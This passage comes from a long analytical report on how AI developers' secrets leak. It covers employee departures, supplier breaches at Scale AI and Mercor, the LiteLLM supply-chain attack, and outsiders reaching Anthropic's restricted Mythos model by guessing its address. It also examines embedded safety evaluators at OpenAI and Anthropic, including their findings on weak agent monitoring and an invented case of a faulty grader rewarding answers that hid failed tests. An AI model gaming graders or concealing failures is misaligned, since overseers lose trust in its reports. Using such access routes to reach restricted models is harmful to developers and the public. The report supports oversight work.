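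A paid notice period, often called garden leave, keeps a departing engineer on the payroll but away from the company's work and its competitors. Six months' leave for an engineer earning $1 million a year would cost $500,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly her knowledge becomes outdated. A launch date may be public by the time she starts her new job, but an insight into chip design could stay useful for years. Employees in California can usually resign at once, so a company there can offer a long paid notice period but will find it hard to impose one.

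None of this removes what the engineer remembers. Prosecutors won a conviction against Ding because he had copied documents, which they could list, date and show to a jury. If he had taken the same ideas to Beijing only in his memory, they would have had little evidence.

Non-compete clauses forbid a former employee to work for a competitor for a set time, so the old employer doesn't have to prove that anyone took or used a secret. They restrict every employee who signs one, including the great majority who would have kept quiet, and employees who can't take a similar job have less power to bargain over pay. English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. California treats nearly all of them as void, even when the employee signed elsewhere.

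OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all based in California, so they have to retain employees mainly through pay and equity that vests over several years. Li presumably had less financial reason to stay at xAI once he had sold his $7 million of shares.

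## Leaks through data contractors and model-testing partners

AI developers also share confidential material with people they don't employ. Data contractors write and grade the examples that models learn from, and partners test new models before the public can use them. In 2025 a newspaper found that strangers could open files from Scale AI, a data contractor. In 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, another data contractor. That same year, outsiders reportedly used a restricted Anthropic model through a supplier's systems.

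### What contractors and partners see

People who grade a chatbot's answers have to see the questions, the answers and the grading rules. A developer that wants its model to give better legal advice, for example, might hire lawyers to write hard questions and score the model's answers. The questions show which skills the developer wants to improve, the rules show what it counts as a good answer, and the low scores show where the model is weak. If the model is new, these lawyers may be among the first outsiders to see it work.

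Developers hire contractors because they need many kinds of experts, often for short periods. Mercor recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature, and its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A supplier like Mercor may know how its customers select data, label it and plan their training. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that these methods are more valuable to steal than a dataset because they are harder for a rival to copy.

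Contractors may see customers' data too. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that reviewers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Launch partners get early access to a model because they can try it on systems and problems the developer doesn't have. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared its Mythos Preview model with a small group of companies that included Apple and Goldman Sachs. Outside safety evaluators may also test models early, and their agreements with the developer can limit what they publish.

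### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) says Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. At least seven confidential manuals described faults in Google's chatbot, Bard, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for dealing with them. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech. xAI's files covered at least ten projects, including one with 700 prompts for improving conversation.

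A document like this stays private only while no one with the link shares it. A contractor who has left the project can still open the document, and so can anyone she sends the link to. Readers don't have to sign in, so the owner may never find out who they were. It isn't publicly known how long the documents were open or whether a competitor read them.

Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. That prevents new readers from using the old links, but it doesn't remove copies people have already made. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't respond.

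It is hard to tell whether Scale lost any customers because of the exposure, since Meta had just bought 49 per cent of the company for $14.3 billion and hired its founder. A competitor now owned nearly half of the company that held Google's manuals, which gave Google a reason to leave even if every link had been secure. Days after Meta's investment, and before Business Insider's report, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. It told Fortune (2025) that it had started doing so before the investment because it needed more specialised data.

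### Forty minutes of malicious software

Mercor's breach began with an attack on software that its customers may not have known it used. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI models. Its founders explain in Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, how they believe attackers took over its releases:

1. Attackers tampered with Trivy, a program that scans other software for security flaws.
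2. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically without specifying a version, and so received the tampered one.
3. The tampered scanner could read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish new versions, because every step of the process ran in the same environment. Those credentials were also long-lived.
4. On 24 March 2026 the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The public software library PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.

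The malicious versions searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Although the software was removed after 40 minutes, the stolen passwords remained valid until their owners changed them.

Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks on computer networks, attributed the figure to the gang, though some news articles repeated it as fact. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that the gang had some of Mercor's internal material, but not that it had four terabytes or any customer's training methods.

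In June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation and named the LiteLLM attack as the cause. According to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor disclosed on its website that the incident had compromised sensitive personal data belonging to clients and customers. This does not establish whether the hackers had learned how AI developers trained their models, which was the developers' main concern.

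Mercor's customers responded to the breach in different ways. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, a spokesperson confirmed in a report cited by PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April, The Next Web reported. A pause keeps new material away from a supplier that may still be insecure, but it does nothing about material already stolen and interrupts the customer's own research.

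The breach did no obvious damage to Mercor's value. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the breach had cost the company Meta's business, but that Mercor was in talks at twice its previous valuation of $10 billion. If investors forgive a breach this quickly, suppliers have less reason to spend heavily on security.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process, separating the steps and moving to credentials that expire. According to *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), attackers compromised the process again on 21 October and published another version that stole credentials.

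### A restricted model and a guessed address

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, so in April 2026 it released the model only to selected partners. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access, but the claim that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks depends on an unnamed source.

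One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's account in Fortune (2026). The group located the model partly by using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group guessed the model's web address. If these accounts are right, the Mercor breach helped outsiders reach a different supplier's systems weeks later. Even a detail as ordinary as how a company names its web addresses can help outsiders find a restricted model.

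Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of effects on its core systems. It did not name the vendor or confirm how the group got in. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from the press, though it may have known more than it said. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

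Using a model through a service is less serious than stealing its weights. Anthropic could cut off the group's access, leaving it with only the answers it had already received, whereas someone who had downloaded Scale's manuals could keep them.

### How copies multiply

A developer can control who opens a file on its own network, record each reader and block uploads, but once it sends the file to a contractor, it depends on the contractor to do these things. According to TechInformed, Mercor's projects could use Slack and the document and database services Notion and Airtable, with logins through Okta. A manual pasted into Slack, Notion and Airtable exists as three copies, each with its own sharing settings and list of accounts.

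Subcontracting adds to the risk of leaks. For one Google project, Scale found workers through platforms it owned, including Outlier and Remotasks, and many of them were independent contractors. According to internal documents described by Futurism, some submitted gibberish and often still got paid. If Scale struggled to tell whether people were doing the work, it probably knew little about how carefully they handled the instructions. Google had an agreement with Scale but may have had none with the workers who read its instructions at home.

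Suppose 20 managers and 400 freelancers can open a manual, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into a stranger's hands during the year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^420 ≈ 0.34,

or about one in three. With only ten accounts it would be 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the accounts fail separately. One bad sharing setting, as at Scale, can expose a file to everyone even if no account is compromised.

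Many developers also use the same suppliers, so one breach can expose several competitors. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and seek more customers there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A supplier with rival customers has to keep their work separate on its own systems, and the customers usually have to trust that it does.

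### When the task gives the client away

The simplest protection is to refer to the client by a code name. Contractors on many Mercor projects don't know whose model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Freelancers can't reveal a client's name they don't know, and a thief may not know which files are worth reading.

But contractors need detailed instructions, and details can identify the client. At Scale, some of the supposedly anonymous files still carried Google's branding. Taking out the logo might not have been enough. Suppose Google hires a supplier under the name Project Heron, and the supplier carefully deletes the word "Google" from these instructions:

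| Instruction to contractors | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|
| "Heron is a chat assistant for the general public." | Very little, since many companies make one |
| "If users ask about their inbox, it should offer to search Gmail." | The client is almost certainly Google |
| "It often ignores the last part of a long question." | Google's model has this weakness |
| "Compare the new version with the one users have now." | Google is testing a replacement |
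| "Finish all grading by 14 May." | Google may need the results for a decision soon afterwards |

The mention of Gmail reveals that all the other lines are about Google too. The supplier could write "the email service" instead, but then contractors couldn't check whether the assistant had described the right buttons and menus. A single invoice or chat message that mentions both Heron and Google would also link every other Heron file to Google.

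Secrecy also creates problems for the contractors. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know whose model she is training can't check whether the work conflicts with her duties to a client. To test whether a code name hides the company's identity, the developer could give the instructions to someone outside the project and ask them to guess the company. If they guess correctly, the developer should treat the instructions as if they named the company.

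### Splitting the work

A developer can also divide a project among several suppliers so that none sees all of it. One supplier might grade legal answers, another medical answers and a third speech. This works best when the secret is the overall mix, such as the share of training devoted to each subject.

Dividing work among several suppliers doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount that leaks. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a year. A developer that uses one supplier has that same chance of losing everything it shares. If it divides the work equally among four, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 19 per cent, but each breach exposes only a quarter of the material. On average, the developer loses the same amount either way.

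The chance of losing all four parts would be about 6 in a million if breaches were unrelated. But suppliers often use the same software, so one attack can affect several of them. The LiteLLM attack reached thousands of companies at once. Splitting the work also means four contracts, four sets of instructions and four groups of graders who may apply the rules differently.

### Keeping the work on the developer's systems

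A developer can have contractors log in to a workspace that it runs itself instead of sending them files. It can then disable downloads, keep its own access log and close accounts on the day a project ends. The supplier would have no reason to put the developer's manuals in public Google Docs, and someone who broke into the supplier's systems would find fewer of them. Contractors could still photograph their screens or describe what they had seen.

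Hosting thousands of strangers also brings them closer to the developer's other systems, so the workspace has to be separate from the main network. Anthropic said the Mythos access had not affected its core systems, which suggests that such separation is useful. The developer has to pay for the workspace and for people to manage the accounts. The supplier still has to assign work and check its quality, but with someone else's tools.

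Each contractor should have an individual login that expires. If 50 people share one password, a log can't show which of them used it, and anyone who leaves still knows it. An access key that expires after an hour is of little use to a thief who needs a day to sort through stolen passwords from thousands of companies. It gives less protection if the thief's program is still running on the contractor's computer and can collect the next key.

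The server should also check whether an account may use a particular model. Someone without permission should not have been able to use Mythos Preview just by knowing or guessing its address. If the contractor's account did have permission, Anthropic would have had to look for other signs of misuse, such as logins from several places at once.

### What an audit can catch

Developers can write security rules into a supplier's contract and reserve the right to inspect its systems. An inspector who tried to open a sample of Scale's project links without signing in might have found the problem before Business Insider did. But an annual inspection would almost certainly not have fallen within the 40 minutes when the malicious LiteLLM versions were available.

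The customer could still have checked how the supplier installed software. Computers that specified an older, safe version of LiteLLM did not receive the malicious one. A rule to wait one day before installing any new version would have had the same effect, but would also delay urgent security fixes by a day. Suppliers with dozens of customers may face dozens of inspections. Customers might accept one shared audit instead, but it would be less likely to test what matters to each of them.

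Some suppliers monitor their workers instead. Lawsuits against Mercor allege that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, and that the breach exposed screenshots and facial biometric data, PYMNTS reports. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If the claims are true, monitoring meant to protect clients' secrets gave hackers more sensitive records to steal.

### Marked copies

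A developer can also set a canary trap for its suppliers by varying the wording slightly in each copy of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. If a manual has nine sentences that can each be written in two ways, there are 2^9 = 512 possible versions, enough to give each of 400 freelancers a different one.

These marks disappear if a journalist paraphrases the manual instead of quoting it. Two freelancers can also compare their copies and mix the differences, producing a version that points to neither of them or to someone innocent. Altered facts would survive a paraphrase, but a false grading rule could spoil the training data.

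A developer can make a leaked set of prompts traceable by adding harmless extra prompts that differ for each supplier. Suppose it sends 700 prompts to each of three suppliers, with 690 shared by all and ten unique to each. If all 700 leak, the unique prompts identify the source. If someone publishes only 20 chosen at random, there is about a 25 per cent chance that they include any of the ten. If 100 of each supplier's 700 prompts are unique, the chance rises to about 96 per cent, but the developer has to write 300 extra prompts, and the suppliers' results become harder to compare.

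Marked copies work only if each recipient gets a separate file, so they can't be used with a shared Google Doc. The marks also show only whose copy leaked, and someone else may have leaked it. If hackers had used a stolen password to take a marked manual from Mercor, the marks might have led investigators to a freelancer who had done nothing wrong.

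## Outside safety evaluators working inside OpenAI

Marked copies can show which supplier a file leaked from, but they are of little use with safety evaluators, whose job includes telling other people what they have learned. A developer has to decide in advance what evaluators may see, where they may work and what they may publish. OpenAI tried several combinations of these rules in 2026, first in two summer reviews and then in agreements with four outside organisations.

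Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test its models before release. Testers can do much of this work by prompting a model and reading its answers. Embedded assessors work on the developer's premises or in its systems, and also see non-public material such as training records and internal logs. They can use this material to check the developer's claims about its own safety, but they also learn things that competitors would like to know.

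### Two reviews in one summer

Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist, investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That allowed at most 18 person-days to study what hundreds of agents had done. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Short visits limit how many secrets an evaluator can learn, but here they probably also made the findings less reliable.

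METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, each sending one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

These rules make it hard to take files out of the office. Evaluators can't lose a laptop while travelling if it stays in the office, and OpenAI can block any drive or network connection it doesn't want visitors to use. But a researcher can still remember a design and leave with that knowledge. The rules also have drawbacks for the evaluators. A company that owns the laptop can record every file they open, so it may learn what they suspect before they have finished. Employees may also speak less frankly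 with an escort in the room.

At the end, the researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. They had found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary before publication, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether a subject gets only one vague sentence because the evaluators found little or because OpenAI cut the rest. A competitor could occasionally guess what was removed from the position of a gap, but would usually learn nothing from a note like "OpenAI removed two paragraphs." METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

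### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire allow more disclosure than the summer pilot did. Under OpenAI's protocol, OpenAI and the assessor first agree on the scope of each engagement, and the assessor then gets the access that scope requires. This can include access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent checks of its safety controls.

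| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI lets it see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data and results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; can't publish what staff say without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
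| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
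| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that models don't try to do so in demanding tests, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Its access is limited to those claims and to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If a record from April points to a problem in March, which is outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for more access.

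OpenAI may refuse Apollo's requests for information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold information merely because the information is unfavourable. But a record of a failed safeguard can be both embarrassing to OpenAI and useful to a competitor, and Apollo can't judge OpenAI's reason for withholding the record without seeing it.

Transluce has a partial answer to this problem. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing a list of refusals need not reveal secrets, and it gives OpenAI an incentive to refuse only when it can defend the decision.

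METR will study misbehaviour in one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's proposal, a broad survey of misalignment. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches within the run. It may therefore find failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but it won't learn whether other runs had them too.

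Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it doesn't make the arrangement an outside check on OpenAI.

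### Approved visitors and approved employees

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts in early December, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is reasonable for outsiders who will read unreleased models' reasoning, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out someone whose earlier work had embarrassed it. Requiring OpenAI to give Transluce a written reason for each rejection, and letting Transluce publish the number of rejections, could discourage this while still allowing OpenAI to refuse a real security risk.

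The Transluce team will work on site, using devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. It may use some of its own software and tests on the models, so it depends less on OpenAI's tools. OpenAI pays for the computing power but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. An assessor that relied on OpenAI's fees might hesitate to criticise it, but so might an unpaid assessor that wants to be invited back.

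OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These rules remove some of the doubt about permission that featured in the dispute over the three dismissed researchers, but only for employees on the list. Anyone else would find it almost impossible to warn the assessors quietly. For example, if an engineer thought her manager had hidden a failed test, OpenAI would learn that she wanted to talk to the assessors before she could discuss it with them.

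OpenAI could allow such warnings and still protect its secrets by letting any employee speak privately to an assessor about a safety concern, while forbidding the assessor to publish or pass on what the employee said without checking it. The assessor would learn where to look, and OpenAI would keep control over the confidential details. OpenAI presumably prefers a list because this arrangement would rely heavily on the assessor's discretion.

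### How a remark becomes a published finding

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent errors, because an employee may misremember something or not know that a colleague has already fixed a problem. It also gives OpenAI considerable control over whether Apollo can publish facts that it can't find in the records.

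Suppose, as an invented example, that an approved engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that a training run went wrong in March. The grader, a program that scores the model's answers, was faulty and gave full marks to answers that hid a failed test. Nobody noticed for 12 days, and the fault affected 40,000 of the run's 650,000 coding tasks. The researcher is interested because a model that earns rewards for hiding failures may learn to deceive its developers.

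Apollo can't publish the remark yet, but it can look for the fault. Its agreement covers the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards. If this run is in scope, Apollo can search for high-scoring answers that concealed a failure, and may be able to confirm the remark without OpenAI's help. Otherwise, it probably has to ask for an attestation.

OpenAI checks with the team responsible and attests to everything the engineer said. When it reads the draft report, however, it asks Apollo to remove the figure of 650,000, which would tell competitors how large the run was. Apollo replaces the figure with a percentage:

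40,000 ÷ 650,000 ≈ 0.06, or about 6 per cent.

It also has to remove the 40,000, because anyone could divide that by 6 per cent to estimate the total. The public can then still learn how common the fault was without competitors learning the size of the run. Redacting a report well is mostly a matter of finding substitutions like this one, which takes longer than deleting a paragraph.

Other responses would leave readers with much less:

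| What happens | What the public might read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI attests and removes only the totals | For 12 days a faulty grader rewarded answers that hid failed tests, in about 6 per cent of coding tasks. |
| OpenAI attests and removes every figure | A faulty grader rewarded answers that hid failed tests. Redactions prevent readers from judging how often. |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the fault in the training records | Either of the statements above, depending on the redactions. |
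| OpenAI declines, and Apollo can't confirm the fault | OpenAI declined to attest to information relevant to this claim, which limits confidence in the conclusion. |

In the last case, readers can't tell whether Apollo heard about a serious fault, a trivial one or a rumour that turned out to be false. OpenAI could make its refusals more informative by saying whether it considers the information wrong, can't verify it, or wants to keep it confidential. A deadline for answering would also help, since Apollo may not be able to investigate further if an attestation arrives after the four months end.

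OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, but it works only if Apollo can describe a redaction's effect without revealing what OpenAI removed. That becomes difficult when the finding itself is confidential. For example, if Apollo concluded that a new training method made models' reasoning harder to read, it might be unable to explain the danger without revealing the method.

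### Results about models that outsiders can't use

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. This keeps competitors from learning what OpenAI has built, but it also withholds from the public results about models that may be more capable than any publicly available one.

The restriction could give readers too favourable a picture. For example, OpenAI's tests might catch deception reliably in a released model but miss most of it in a newer internal one. If Transluce published only the result for the released model, readers might reasonably conclude that the tests work. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but in this case even a careful warning might hint at the result for the internal model.

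Delaying publication would harm the public less than banning it permanently. It is unclear from Transluce's announcement whether Transluce may publish results about an internal model once OpenAI has released it. An agreement could allow publication on the release date, when the model's existence is no longer secret, or after six months if OpenAI doesn't release it. Some information would need longer protection, because an unusual design may stay valuable for years after launch. But people need to hear about a dangerous fault while it still matters, so a delay suits commercial details better than safety findings.

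Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce and its usual contact at OpenAI disagree over access or redactions, it can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. This makes it harder for managers to hide bad news from the people meant to supervise them. But the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, so nobody entirely outside the organisation is guaranteed to see the results that Transluce can't publish.

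### What employee-like access would mean

Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" followed a similar pledge by Anthropic. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Several outside critics agree with the three dismissed researchers that OpenAI has retreated from the promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots", and also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack. Thezvi adds that none of the assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has final say over much of what the assessors investigate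 and gives each of them different terms.

The objection about Slack is important and hard to satisfy. An assessor could use Slack to learn what employees worry about and whether the official records leave anything out. But employees also discuss unreleased products there, and a hacker found details of OpenAI's technology there in 2023. Redacting years of informal conversation in advance would be impractical. OpenAI could instead let an assessor search the channels of the team under review on a company device, without letting her copy messages. She would still see some secrets unrelated to her work, but probably far fewer than with full access.

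OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the criticism, because an assessor can have deep access to one training run and still know nothing about the company's other work.

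"Employee-like" is also an ambiguous promise because OpenAI keeps many of its own staff out of its most secret projects. An ordinary engineer may know less about a restricted model than an assessor with permission to study it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a more precise standard. It calls for assessors to have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. It also calls for candid, direct, one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of this standard.

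Developers' main objection to giving outside evaluators this access is that they could carry secrets to rivals. METR, for example, has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. Its researchers could leak secrets without stealing anything. Someone who has seen how one company solved a difficult problem may ask an unusually well-informed question at the next, or dismiss an idea because she knows it failed elsewhere.

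A cooling-off period would require an assessor to wait before working with a competitor. Transluce's announcement mentions no such period. An organisation that spent four months at each developer and waited six months between them would need 34 months to assess four developers, instead of 16 without the waits. Applying the rule to individuals rather than organisations would cause less delay, because Apollo or METR could send different people to each company. They would have to keep those teams from sharing what they had learned, which would also prevent useful comparisons. A ban on taking a job at a rival would probably be hard to enforce in California, where courts reject nearly all non-compete agreements.

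### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has promised broader access than OpenAI's November agreements provide. Anthropic's October agreement lets METR staff use its internal systems, with certain subjects off limits. METR can also object publicly to a redaction, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep its redactions narrow.

METR's most revealing work at Anthropic so far was an earlier, separate project. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup was probably due to AI. METR accepts no payment for such work, though developers give it access to their models.

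METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Unlike in OpenAI's summer pilot, METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended significantly on the removed evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust METR, even if they can't check its reasoning. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

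Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This argument better justifies withholding the causes of the speed-up than its size, because a competitor could copy a method but could do much less with an estimate of how much time it saved.

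Anthropic had a financial interest in how the report read because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it allowed METR to publish an awkward conclusion. Anthropic shared a private version of its report with METR for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The published disagreement is some evidence that Anthropic used its redactions to protect methods rather than to suppress criticism, though outsiders can't rule out that it did both.

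### What AEF-1 requires of evaluators

Transluce will describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR also used the AEF-1 checklist in the *Frontier Risk Report*. Under AEF-1, the company under review must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. If evaluators all use the same checklist, readers can more easily compare the conditions they worked under.

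Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves large gaps. Its employment question covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

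These gaps have already left two evaluators' ties to AI developers out of METR's checklists. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR evidently didn't hide the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for them. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his recent job at OpenAI.

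An evaluator's discussions about future jobs can affect the risk of leaks as well as her judgment. If she hopes to work for the company under review, she has a reason to judge it leniently. If she hopes to join a competitor, she has a reason to remember confidential details that would be useful there. Asking evaluators about any job discussions in the past year would cover both risks. The question would be intrusive, but developers' own employees routinely face stricter ones when they handle sensitive work.

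AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although it requires the evaluator to disclose the competitor's shares. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now has deep access to OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue its work. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or receives information from it. Still, OpenAI would be wise to ask what Goodfire's investors can see, as Google presumably asked about Scale when Meta bought nearly half of it.

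Bak-Coleman also doubts that any checklist can stop evaluators from worrying whether a company will invite them back. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum proposes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if an evaluator criticises its host. It would let developers redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, sensitive customer information, privacy, security or public safety. A law or an industry-wide agreement could give evaluators a right to return, but a developer that invites them voluntarily can choose a less troublesome group next time.

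## What developers publish by mistake, by choice and by law

An evaluator's report reaches the public only after the developer has read the draft. Developers also publish a great deal themselves and don't always check it as carefully. Anthropic accidentally put confidential files on the open internet twice within a week in March 2026, with no insider, supplier or hacker involved.

### Drafts that were public by default

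Anthropic stores the articles, images and documents for its website in a content management system, software for preparing and publishing web pages. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that every file uploaded to the system was public unless someone marked it private. The website didn't link to unpublished drafts, but anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve them without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the files for Fortune and found close to 3,000 that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages.

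Many of the files were unused banners and logos. But Fortune (2026) reported that one was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced, and its cybersecurity risks. Other files gave details of an invitation-only retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

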